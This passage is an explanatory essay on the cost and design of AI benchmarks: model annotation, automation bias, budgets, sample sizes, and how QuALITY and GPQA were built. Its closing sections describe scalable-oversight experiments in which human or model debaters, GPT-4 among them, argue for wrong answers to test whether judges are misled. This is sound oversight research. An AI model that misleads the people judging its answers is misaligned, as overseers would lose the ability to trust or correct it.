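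The FrontierMath review also shows that AI models have become useful for finding errors in benchmarks. They can attempt every problem many times and flag suspicious answers, so experts can focus on those. The human review confirmed a serious problem that the benchmark's original vetting had missed.

### Language models as annotators

A builder can also use a language model to label the data. Eckman and colleagues summarise research from 2025 in which models' labels closely matched people's on narrow, structured tasks and were sometimes better than crowdworkers'. Models did worse on subjective or ambiguous material. They also label borderline cases inconsistently and show some of the same biases as survey respondents, such as a tendency to agree with any statement they are given and to prefer the first option on a list.

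A model is therefore a better choice for deciding whether an article mentions a strike than for deciding whether a joke is offensive. The builder can test whether a model suits a task by giving it the same instructions and gold set as the human annotators, then comparing its agreement with each person to the agreement between people. If two trained annotators agree with each other on 85 per cent of items and the model agrees with each of them on 84 per cent, it is about as consistent with them as another annotator would be.

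Even an accurate model can lead a study to a false conclusion if it makes more errors in one group than in another. Suppose the sociologist compares 10,000 articles from national newspapers with 10,000 from local ones, and 1,000 articles in each group report a protest. The model produces no false positives, but it finds 950 of these articles in the national papers and only 700 in the local ones, perhaps because local reporters write about "residents gathering" instead of "demonstrators". Its overall accuracy is 98.25 per cent, yet the sociologist would conclude that national papers published 36 per cent more articles reporting protests than local ones, when the numbers are equal. To prevent this, people should label a random sample from each group, plus extra articles that are likely to mention a protest, and the sociologist should correct the totals for the errors this reveals.

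The same thing can happen when a model marks the answers to a benchmark. Researchers who cleaned up Omni-MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, scored five leading models with two AI judges. The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking. People examined cases in which the judges disagreed on sound questions and found that Omni-Judge, the older judge made for this benchmark, was wrong in 96.4 per cent of them.

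Eckman and colleagues conclude that labels from models cannot be validated without outside reference data, and that evaluation becomes circular if no people are involved. People should therefore label at least a random sample of a benchmark's test set, even if a model labels the rest.

### When people review a model's labels

A common compromise is to have a model label the data and people correct the labels. This is faster and cheaper than labelling from scratch, but people may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

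Jacob Beck and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment that Eckman and Kreuter, two of the researchers involved, describe in their course. Participants saw a small table of a company's carbon emissions and a number that an AI had supposedly read from it. They had to say whether the number was correct and, if not, enter the right one. In one example, the table gave 533 for a category of emissions in 2020, but the AI's suggestion was 523. Someone reading the table without a suggestion would be unlikely to write 523, but a reviewer comparing the two numbers at a glance can easily miss the difference. Eckman and colleagues conclude that pre-filled labels can introduce automation bias.

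In a benchmark, the type of labelling error that remains matters as much as the number. Suppose a model labels all the data and gets 10 per cent wrong. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of these errors and leave every correct label unchanged, so 4 per cent of the final labels are wrong. People labelling from scratch might do no better. But the remaining errors are all answers that the model gave. If it takes the test and gives the same answers again, it scores 94 per cent, although only 90 per cent of its answers are right. A model that answers everything correctly scores 96 per cent, so the benchmark shows a gap of 2 points instead of the true 10.

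A builder who uses pre-filled labels can measure how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions by planting some and counting how many the reviewers catch. The builder can also have other annotators label a random sample of the items without suggestions. If the reviewed labels agree with the model much more often than these independent labels do, the reviewers are probably accepting too many suggestions. It is also safer to pre-fill labels with a model that will not later be tested on the benchmark.

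## What annotation costs and how to spend the budget

Independent labels, planted errors and expert audits all take paid time, so a builder has to decide how many of each to pay for. The total cost depends on a few numbers, most of which the builder can estimate from a small pilot.

### A cost formula

Suppose the finished benchmark needs N items, and a share y of the items that people write survives checking. Each item takes w hours to write and gets k labels, each label takes t hours, and everyone earns p dollars an hour. With platform fees F and the builder's own staff time S, the total cost is

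C = (N / y) × (w + k × t) × p + F + S.

For found items, w is close to zero, but y can be very small. SWE-bench kept only about one pull request in 40.

Bowman and Dahl's estimate of over $1 million for the large crowdsourced test illustrates the formula. They assumed one minute to write an NLI item, 45 seconds for each of ten labels, and pay of $15 an hour. An item then takes 8.5 minutes and costs $2.125, so 500,000 items cost $1,062,500. If a tenth of the items fail the checks, workers have to write and label about 556,000, and the cost rises to $1.18 million, or $2.36 for each item kept. This leaves out platform fees and staff, and Bowman and Dahl call their times very optimistic. Labelling takes 7.5 of the 8.5 minutes, so collecting three labels per item instead of ten would cut the cost from $1.18 million to about $451,000.

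Expert-written questions cost far more than crowdsourced ones. Suppose a specialist takes two hours to write a question, three others take 45 minutes each to check it, and all of them earn $60 an hour. Each question then takes 4.25 hours of work and costs $255, or 120 times as much as the crowdsourced item. A set of 1,000 costs $255,000 if every question passes review.

If only 70 per cent of the questions pass the checks, the cost rises to about $364,000. The builder can save some of this by checking in stages. If the first checker catches every bad question, the other two review only the good ones, and the total falls to about $326,000.

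The share of written items that are usable matters most when the builder keeps only items that a model gets wrong. In the second round of Adversarial NLI, workers wrote about twelve hypotheses for each one that qualified. This kind of test becomes more expensive to write as models improve.

### Published prices and estimates

Some dataset makers have published what they paid. The table includes three prices from the crowdsourcing experiments by Vania and colleagues and by Nangia and colleagues. It also includes the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam, which offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

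| Data | Published amount | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| NLI pairs written by crowdworkers | $1,791 for about 3,000 | $0.60 |
| Reading questions, writers with instructions only | $1.75 per usable question | $1.75 |
| Reading questions, writers trained with feedback | $3.76 per usable question | $3.76 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 in prizes, 2,500 questions | $200 |

The $200 is an average over all the questions, most of which earned no prize money. It leaves out the reviewers and later audits, so it understates what the exam would have cost if its makers had paid everyone by the hour.

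For other expert benchmarks, the published figures cover people and tasks, not cost. HealthBench tests how well models handle conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations and wrote the scoring criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. The 220 released tasks average five per occupation.

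The next table uses such figures to give rough cost estimates at $60 an hour. The hours per item are assumptions, except for the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, where the makers reported the engineers' total hours.

| Work | Hours | Estimated pay |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 5,000 conversations | 1 each (assumed) | $300,000 |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | 10 each (assumed) | $132,000 |
| A second expert to solve 350 FrontierMath problems | 5 each (assumed) | $105,000 |
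| Repair of 200 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 404 in total (published) | $24,000 |

Every estimate doubles at $120 an hour. Even at that rate, a second solver for FrontierMath looks like good value, since a later review corrected or removed 42 per cent of its problems.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items determines how precise a score is. If a model answers a share a of n items correctly, the standard error is

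SE = √(a × (1 − a) / n),

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that scores 90 per cent on 250 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250), or 1.9 percentage points. The interval is therefore 90 plus or minus 3.7 points, or roughly 86 to 94 per cent. To halve its width, the builder needs four times as many items. With the expert questions above, that means paying $255,000 instead of about $64,000.

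A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both models answer the same items. If a test happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes little. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of items per model, the estimated difference is most precise when the models share as many items as possible. This matters most when people grade the outputs, because the builder pays for each graded answer and may be tempted to give each model a different sample.

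Let δ be the true difference between the models, and d the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

items. This chance of detecting a real difference is the test's statistical power. The table compares the result with the number of items each model would need if the two answered separate samples.

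| True accuracies | Separate samples, items per model | Same items | Assumed share that only one model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | about 24,600 | about 3,900 | 5% |
| 98% and 98.1% | about 300,000 | about 39,000 | 0.5% |

The stronger pair, whose models are right 98 and 98.1 per cent of the time, needs ten times as many shared items as the weaker pair, not a hundred times as many, as Bowman and Dahl say. Their figure would be right if the stronger models also disagreed on 5 per cent of items, because the difference in accuracy is ten times smaller. But the stronger models can disagree on at most 3.9 per cent of items, and if they are similar, they will disagree on far fewer.

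At $2.36 each, 39,000 crowdsourced items cost about $92,000, so even this comparison is affordable if the task is simple. With expert questions at $255 each, the same comparison would cost nearly $10 million. Using harder questions is much cheaper for an expert benchmark, because they lower scores to a range where a few thousand items can separate the models, or a few hundred if the models differ by several points.

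Adding more items also doesn't help if the labels aren't accurate enough. An estimated 1.7 per cent of GSM8K's problems are bad. If models scored 98 per cent on a test with that share of bad problems, it would mostly be measuring how they respond to its mistakes.

### More items or more labels

A builder who can afford 1,500 labels could label 1,500 items once or 500 items three times. Many well-known benchmarks, including MNLI and ImageNet, combine several people's labels for each item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that labeling more items once each is usually better for comparing two models.

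They consider questions with two possible answers, and annotators who give the correct one with probability q, which is above one half. Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between the models by a factor of 2q − 1. If q is 0.8 and the true difference is 5 points, the expected measured difference is 3 points. With a majority vote of three annotators, the label is correct with probability

3q² − 2q³ = 0.896,

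and the measured difference grows to about 4 points, or 1.32 times as much. But the builder can afford only a third as many items, which makes the random error √3, or 1.73, times as large. The loss outweighs the gain. For any value of q, three labels increase the measured difference by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5.

Suppose two models are right 80 and 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The better model scores higher about 97 per cent of the time with 1,500 items labelled once, and about 93 per cent of the time with 500 items labelled three times.

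The proof applies to sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also used a computer to check nearly five billion combinations of settings, including very small tests, and found no real exception under their assumptions. The most important assumption is that label errors don't favour the worse model. Labels that a model has pre-filled can easily violate this assumption.

Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the answer that most of the annotator population would give. If most annotators misread the instructions, a single label will usually be wrong, and a majority vote will be wrong even more often. They therefore recommend collecting several labels per item in a pilot before collecting one label per item for the full test set.

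They also name two cases in which their advice may not apply. One is when the items themselves are expensive, as newly written ones are. The argument above can be extended to include writing time. If writing takes w hours and each label takes t, the builder should prefer one label to three when

(w + 3t) / (w + t) > (1 + 2q(1 − q))².

If labels are right 80 per cent of the time, one label per item is better than three as long as writing an item takes less than about 1.7 times as long as labelling it. Bowman and Dahl's NLI items are just within this limit, since they take one minute to write and 45 seconds to label. The expert questions take two hours to write and 45 minutes to label, so three labels would be better. But if the experts are right 95 per cent of the time, one label is better until writing takes about nine times as long as labelling. A builder therefore needs to know how reliable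 the annotators are before choosing the number of labels, and can use a pilot to find out.

The other case is when the builder wants to know how accurate a model is, not just which model is better. With labels that are right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect model would score only 95 per cent. A majority vote of three labels per item raises this to 99.3 per cent.

A cheaper way to get an accurate score is to label each item once and have experts carefully relabel a random sample to estimate q. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on a question with two answers is

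aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q at 0.9 and a measured accuracy of 82 per cent, the true accuracy is 90 per cent. The correction fails if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

A model can also do some of the labelling, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this can at best halve the number of human labels needed to test the strongest models.

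### Questions without a single right answer

Scoring models against the full spread of annotators' opinions instead of a majority label requires many ratings of each item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings between rating more items and having more people rate each item. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of ratings on toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language, and two questions about job-related tweets. They then simulated one AI model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's, and another whose answers were partly random. For each way of dividing the ratings, they tested whether the difference between the models was statistically significant.

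They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, while total variation compares the share of people who chose each answer with the share of model responses that did, and adds up the differences. The table gives the smallest number of ratings that revealed the difference between the models when 30 per cent of the worse model's answer distribution was noise. The number of ratings per item that worked best is in brackets.

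| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The accuracy results largely agree with Dorner and Hardt. One or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth has twelve possible answers, and Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only two. For total variation, the best number of ratings per item was always far above the three to five that benchmark builders often collect. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that builders often need more than ten raters per item, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

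A builder should not copy these numbers directly. With 1,000 ratings and 120 people per comment, the test would contain only eight comments, and the best result for the twelve-category tweets used a single tweet. Such small tests work in the simulation because the worse model has the same kind of weakness on every item. A real model might handle insults well but miss sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data because that would have been too expensive.

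Their results also depend on the statistical method. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of ratings for total variation fell to between one and eight. The simulations are good evidence that the number of ratings should depend on the metric, but weak evidence for any particular number.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion for ratings on a scale, such as "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". It found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, and that up to 100 could give more reliable results for the same budget.

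These two studies treat every rating as coming from a different person. In practice, one strict annotator may rate hundreds of comments and affect the scores of all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits and found that reliable comparisons needed a larger budget and more raters. For one metric on the chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. A builder should therefore recruit more people, not just ask the same few for more ratings.

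Research on emotion labels, by contrast, favors spreading labels over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each additional label helped to predict how the rest of a panel would vote on an item. On all three datasets, the second additional label helped only about a third as much as the first. In a simulation with a fixed budget, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them in all 15 cases tested, and significantly better in 14. This study aimed to predict opinions across a whole collection, whereas Pandita and colleagues wanted to distinguish two models.

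The safest approach is to collect perhaps 20 ratings for each of 50 varied items, choose the metric, and then simulate different ways of spending the rest of the budget. Korn and Welty have released their simulator for this. Regardless of the simulation's results, the builder should also set a minimum number of items large enough to cover everything the test is supposed to include.

### The builder's own time

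Annotators' pay is only part of the cost. *Data collection for AI alignment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists other work that annotation requires, including finding and training suitable people, setting their pay, writing instructions, building an interface, scheduling the work and detecting bad data.

In 2022 Matt Putz and Rudolf Laine considered founding a company to collect data for researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want. They interviewed about 15 of these researchers. One member of the OpenAI team behind WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, estimated that data collection had taken about 60 per cent of the team's effort. Another researcher said that writing quality-control examples, screening raters and revising instructions had taken a month on one project, and that their team would pay about three times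 as much for much better data.

Putz and Laine nevertheless dropped the plan, because existing suppliers were doing a decent job and demand seemed too small. Much of the difficulty came from working with people at all. Explaining an idea reliably could take longer than doing the task oneself, and some researchers found that, however much they paid, they could improve quality further only by spending their own time. The interviews were mostly about training data, and a benchmark needs far fewer examples, but much of the preparation is the same for 1,000 items as for 100,000.

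This preparation can take up most of a small benchmark's budget. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, one month of preparation costs more than twice as much as 2,000 crowdsourced items at $2.36 each, so saving on labels makes little sense. For the 500,000-item test, the same month would add less than 1 per cent to the cost.

Reusing data takes staff time too. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, including one behind WiC, the SuperGLUE task about word senses. The WiC team expected existing resources to make the work easy, but ran into many decisions it should have considered at the start. The creator also warned that the first version of a dataset will almost certainly not be the final one, so a realistic budget includes money for redoing some of the work.

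### Fair pay

Many platforms pay by the task, so the hourly wage depends on how long the dataset builder thinks a task takes. At $15 an hour, a label expected to take 45 seconds pays just under 19 cents. If careful work takes 90 seconds, the annotator earns only $7.50 an hour and has a reason to hurry. Paying $15 an hour for the actual time would raise the cost of Bowman and Dahl's test from $1.18 million to about $2.2 million.

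A builder can avoid passing this cost on to workers by timing them in the pilot and setting the price accordingly. The time should include reading the instructions, taking the qualification test and writing items that later fail the checks. Leaving out these hours makes a benchmark look cheaper only because the workers aren't paid for them.

Some projects have turned annotation into a game that people play for free. Bowman and Dahl point out that experts have to spend time making the task enjoyable, that many kinds of task don't work as games, and that unpaid work raises ethical problems.

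### Who can afford to build

High costs also affect what benchmarks contain. One team that Orr and Crawford interviewed filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, to test whether models can recognise actions and body positions. Most of the people filmed were computer science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. The team wanted a better balance but didn't have the resources to keep recruiting. A standard model did worse on the women than on the men, and having so few women makes the estimate of this difference less precise.

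All 18 creators worked in the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe or Australia. Orr and Crawford looked for creators of datasets that were highly cited or used in large commercial models, so the sample partly reflects where influential datasets come from. Koch and colleagues found a similar concentration in their much larger study of dataset use.

Bowman and Dahl expect million-dollar benchmarks to be rare, and to reinforce the field's focus on a few languages and tasks that already have plenty of data. But at the same pay and speed, $1.18 million could buy 25,000 items in each of 20 languages instead of 500,000 in English. If two models disagree on 5 per cent of items, the English test could detect a difference of about 0.09 points, and each of the smaller tests a difference of about 0.4 points. Few decisions depend on a tenth of a point in English, and many languages have no good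 test. The 20 tests would need more staff, however, because each language requires its own instructions, annotators and checks.

### The cost of a poor measure

Bowman and Dahl argue that researchers should compare the price of a better benchmark with the time and computing power they waste when they cannot measure progress. They note that public estimates put the cost of GPT-3 at over $10 million, and that a single machine translation project used more than $1 million of computing. Even their 500,000-item test is not extravagant by this standard.

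A rough calculation shows how many teams would have to use a benchmark to justify its price. Suppose testing an idea costs a team $20,000 in salaries and computing, and a better benchmark saves one team in ten from wasting that money on a false lead. The benchmark then saves an average of $2,000 per team. At that rate, the $255,000 expert set pays for itself after about 128 teams have used it, and the $1.18 million crowdsourced set after about 590. For a company choosing between two expensive training runs, a single better decision could justify the price.

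These savings depend on the benchmark measuring the right thing, and adding items doesn't ensure that. SNLI is large but still has annotation artifacts. A builder should therefore spend the first part of the budget on a pilot to check for such flaws, and pay for more items only once the pilot's items measure what they should.

One of GLUE's creators told Orr and Crawford that people mostly hope to find suitable data "rather than trying to create the data that they want", and wanted researchers to be more willing to work with annotators. Few do, partly because the team that builds a benchmark pays for all of it, while most of the savings go to the other teams that use it.

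## Two commissioned datasets from start to finish

QuALITY (2021) and GPQA (2023) are multiple-choice tests from researchers at New York University, who paid people to write every question. QuALITY's questions are about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, and GPQA's are graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The QuALITY team also paid people to attempt its questions without enough time to read the text, and the GPQA team paid people without the right training to attempt its questions. Both teams wanted evidence that such people would often fail.

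### Why exams and quizzes would not do

People who use AI for difficult work increasingly have to judge answers they cannot check themselves. Scalable oversight is research on how they could do this. In sandwiching experiments, a model's knowledge falls between that of non-experts and that of experts, and the non-experts try to match the experts with the model's help.

These experiments need questions that the judges cannot answer alone, because otherwise their success is no evidence that the help worked. The official answers must also be correct, or researchers cannot tell whether the model misled the judges. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, David Rein, who created GPQA, calls scalable oversight a major motivation for the dataset.

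*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gives a different reason for creating its dataset. Most of the best models could then process only a few hundred words at a time, and the team wanted to encourage the development of models that understand long documents. But within months, members of the same group were using a draft of the dataset for oversight experiments, in which limited reading time stood in for a lack of expertise.

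Existing reading tests suited neither purpose. The passages in RACE, a large collection of school exam questions, average about 320 words, which take only a minute or two to read. TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, supplies several documents per question, but a short excerpt is usually enough to answer it. NarrativeQA uses whole books and film scripts, but its question writers worked from summaries, and over 60 per cent of the questions are "who" or "what" questions. Many of the works are famous, so a model's training data may include text about them.

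Science exam results don't show how an intelligent outsider with a search engine would do, because students take the exams after studying the subject and usually without the internet. Many exam questions are also online with their answers, so the outsider could look them up.

### Writing QuALITY

Pang and colleagues commissioned new questions but used existing texts. They chose 381 that anyone may reuse freely: 285 pieces of fiction from Project Gutenberg (mostly science fiction), 66 articles from the magazine *Slate* and 30 other pieces of nonfiction. They also tried transcripts of everyday conversations, but stopped after 12 because the question writers found it very hard to write difficult questions about them.

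The team advertised for writers on Upwork, received 169 applications, paid 37 applicants $30 each for a trial task and hired 22. Half of those hired had taught English or literature at a high school or college, and two wrote novels. For each text, two writers independently wrote ten questions with four options each. The writers worked in three rounds and received detailed feedback after each.

Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions: most people with unlimited time chose the writer's answer, most of them considered the question clear, and most people with only 45 seconds got it wrong. The third condition discouraged easy questions, and the first two discouraged confusing ones, which hurried readers might also get wrong. On average, 42% of questions earned the bonus, which brought the writers' pay to about $21 an hour.

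This resembles adversarial collection, except that the writers tried to stump a person in a hurry instead of a model. Pang and colleagues avoided using a model because models did so badly on these questions that the writers would have learned little from their failures, and because a test aimed at one model's weaknesses might not have been fair to all models.

### Checking QuALITY with and without a time limit

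The checkers were 45 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test that 148 people took. In the timed check, they first read a question and its options, then opened the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords before it disappeared, and five more seconds to answer. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer. One question in every ten tested effort by asking for something a quick search could find, such as who spoke a certain line. The workers got 83.8 per cent of these right, so most were trying, but they answered only 48.2 per cent of the writers' questions correctly.

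Five workers attempted each question under the time limit. If most of them failed, the question was eligible for a subset called QuALITY-HARD. The other questions stayed in the dataset as its easier half, so anyone who wants only questions that are hard to answer by skimming has to use the hard subset.

The workers improved with practice, from 39.5 per cent correct in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers had learned better ways to search. If so, some questions that counted as hard early in the project would have counted as easy later.

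In the untimed check, three to five workers read each text in full and answered all 20 questions. They also judged whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was most tempting. The team paid each worker $6.50 per text, plus 50 cents for each question on which the worker's answer and judgement of clarity both matched the majority. The team kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority considered it clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4 per cent) passed, and 3,360 of these were hard.

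Each question that passed cost $9.10, including spending on questions that failed, so the whole dataset cost about $61,000. Writers received about $1.75 per question. The five timed answers cost about $1.80, and the untimed ones between $2.20 and $3.70, so the team spent two to three times as much on checking as on writing. Platform fees and discarded questions account for the rest of the $9.10.

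### Writing and checking GPQA

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions in GPQA, which stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". A second expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, and the writer then revised it once. Another expert answered the revised version. Finally, three highly skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web. Large bonuses for correct answers encouraged them to persist, and they spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question.

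The experts earned nearly $100 an hour. A rough budget allows 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each non-expert check, or two hours in total. Half of that time goes to the non-experts, who are expected to answer incorrectly. The whole project cost about $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary. At $200 per question, that would pay for about 600 questions. The main version has 448, so each of these cost about $270, roughly 30 times as much as a question in QuALITY.

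Across all the questions written, the experts chose the official answer 65 per cent of the time and the non-experts 34 per cent. An expert who disagrees with the writer may have found a bad question or made a mistake. The team read all the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting these as agreement raises the experts' figure to about 74 per cent, so up to 26 per cent of the original questions may be flawed.

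The team dealt with this by selecting a stricter subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. For each question, either both experts had to answer correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. Diamond is expensive, at about $600 per question.

A rough calculation suggests that few flawed questions pass the expert check. Suppose 26 per cent of the original questions are flawed, and an expert picks the official answer to a flawed question only by luck, one time in four. Two experts then both pick it for one flawed question in 16. To reach 65 per cent overall, the experts must be right on about 79 per cent of the sound questions, so both are right on about 62 per cent of those. The flawed share of the questions that pass is

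(0.26 × 0.0625) / (0.26 × 0.0625 + 0.74 × 0.62) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

The true share could be higher, because experts may have the same misconception as the writer. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The process could leave errors uncorrected, as it did in one question about quantum computing. The question attributed a mathematical description to a quantum state that belongs to a quantum channel, an operation that changes states. The second expert pointed this out, but only after the single round of revision had ended. A question with such an error can still be answerable. The first expert noted that one could find the answer by elimination, and a physicist from outside the project could also tell which option was right.

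The remaining errors are hard to find because people without the expertise cannot reliably judge the answers, which is also what makes the questions useful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to look for wrong labels, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models mostly guessed, while stronger ones tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. This could mean that the official answer is wrong, or that the wrong option is as tempting as its writer intended. The audit did not settle which, because doing so requires that expertise.

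### What the human and model scores show

The table compares the two datasets. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either.

| | QuALITY | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the main version | 6,737 | 448 |
| Questions in the selected subset | 3,360 (HARD) | 198 (Diamond) |
| Cost per question in the main version | $9.10 | about $270 |
| People with the full text or the expertise | 93.5% | 65% |
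| People without them | 48.2% | 34% |
| Best model at release | 55.4% | 39% |

The human scores for GPQA cover every question written. For QuALITY, three new readers answered 367 questions that had already passed the checks, and their majority answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time, or 89.1 per cent on the hard subset. QuALITY therefore looks more reliable than GPQA partly because it measured human accuracy after removing bad questions.

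The best early model on QuALITY was DeBERTaV3, using excerpts selected by another program. Given only the questions and options, it still scored 43.3 per cent, so these contain clues that a trained model can use. Simple word matching does not explain this, since always choosing the option that shares the most words with the text scores only 26.6 per cent. The baseline for judging whether a model has used the text should therefore be 43.3 per cent, not the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

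The evidence that the questions require understanding the whole text is weaker than the evidence that skimming is not enough. Even for the hard subset, the untimed readers judged that only about a quarter of the questions needed a third or more of the text, though they often disagreed. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for long documents, reused 202 of the questions, correcting or deleting faulty ones, and found that extracted paragraphs were enough to solve most of them. Pang and colleagues warn that both the texts and the questions come mainly from educated, relatively privileged people in the United States, so a good score shows only that a model handles mainstream American English.

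*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA's Diamond subset, only five points above the non-experts' score on the full set. GPQA was therefore difficult to use for its original purpose in 2023, because judges can gain little expertise from a model that barely outperforms them.

### Debates about unread stories

The first oversight experiments on QuALITY failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, with supporting quotations. Crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They did better with the quotations than with the text alone, but adding the arguments did not help further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension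 Questions* (2022) found that letting the two sides respond to each other once did not help either.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and did not show judges the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers over as many rounds as the judge wanted, and could reveal short quotations. Most of the 19 participants belonged to the university's debate team. The judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. With GPT-4 as the debater, the two methods did equally well.

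This study relied on nearly every part of QuALITY's design. Michael and colleagues took only hard questions about fiction that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and left out those that needed just a sentence or two of context. The wrong answer was the option that untimed readers had most often called the best distractor, a judgement originally collected as feedback for the writers. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. They could hardly have reached 84 per cent accuracy without the debates, which is what an oversight experiment needs. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same arrangement with language models as debaters, and with both people and models as judges.

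In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) object that the judges' disadvantage in such studies is artificial because it comes only from researchers hiding the text. People supervising a very capable AI may see everything and still be unable to follow it, a situation GPQA can represent. They tested both datasets and several others, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate helped the judges when they could not see a text that the debaters had. On GPQA and other tasks where nothing was hidden, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

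The encouraging result on QuALITY may therefore not carry over to differences in knowledge or skill. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge models had less practice at judging debates than at answering questions, so debate might help human judges more. Their results still show why the two datasets are not interchangeable. A debater can prove that a sentence is in a story by quoting it, but a chemist's argument may depend on facts that the judge cannot check.

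### GPQA as a general measure of scientific ability

GPQA is much better known as a test of how capable models are. Rein's interviewer says that every major AI lab uses it this way, and Epoch AI chose Diamond as one of the first two benchmarks for its public hub of test results. It suits this use because its questions are hard, a program can mark them, and the scores are repeatable. Epoch AI's own scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large differed from the developers' published scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points. With 198 questions, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain these differences.

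People can still draw the wrong conclusion from repeatable scores. A rising score on GPQA is good evidence that models know more biology, physics and chemistry and reason better about them, until scores are so high that further gains could come from predicting which wrong answers the question writers marked as correct. It is much weaker evidence of general scientific ability, because the questions cover only those three sciences and are all multiple choice with four options. Scientists also have to choose problems, design experiments and notice when a result makes no sense.

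The selection of questions narrows the test further, because Diamond favours questions that outsiders could not answer with a search engine. An oversight experiment needs such questions, but they give specialised knowledge more weight than it has in ordinary scientific work. The website From the New World argues that GPQA therefore does not test reasoning at all. That goes too far, since reasoning could help rule out options in the quantum computing question. But the score does not show whether a model failed a question because it lacked one obscure fact or because it reasoned badly.

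Comparisons with human experts are the least reliable use of GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page describes Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD experts score 65 per cent and skilled non-experts 34 per cent, but both figures come from the full set of questions. Diamond includes only questions that most non-experts got wrong. Three non-experts tried each question, so at most one was right, and their accuracy on Diamond cannot be above 33 per cent. At least one of the two experts also had to answer each question correctly, and in most cases both did, so the experts must have scored well above 65 per cent on Diamond. A model that scores 70 per cent on Diamond has therefore not outperformed them. A fair comparison would need new experts who played no part in choosing the questions.

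Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) now calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. High scores are useful for oversight research, however, because the best models now answer far more of the questions correctly than the non-experts did. Researchers can finally use the questions to test whether a model can help people who lack the expertise, and whether those people notice when it argues for a wrong answer.

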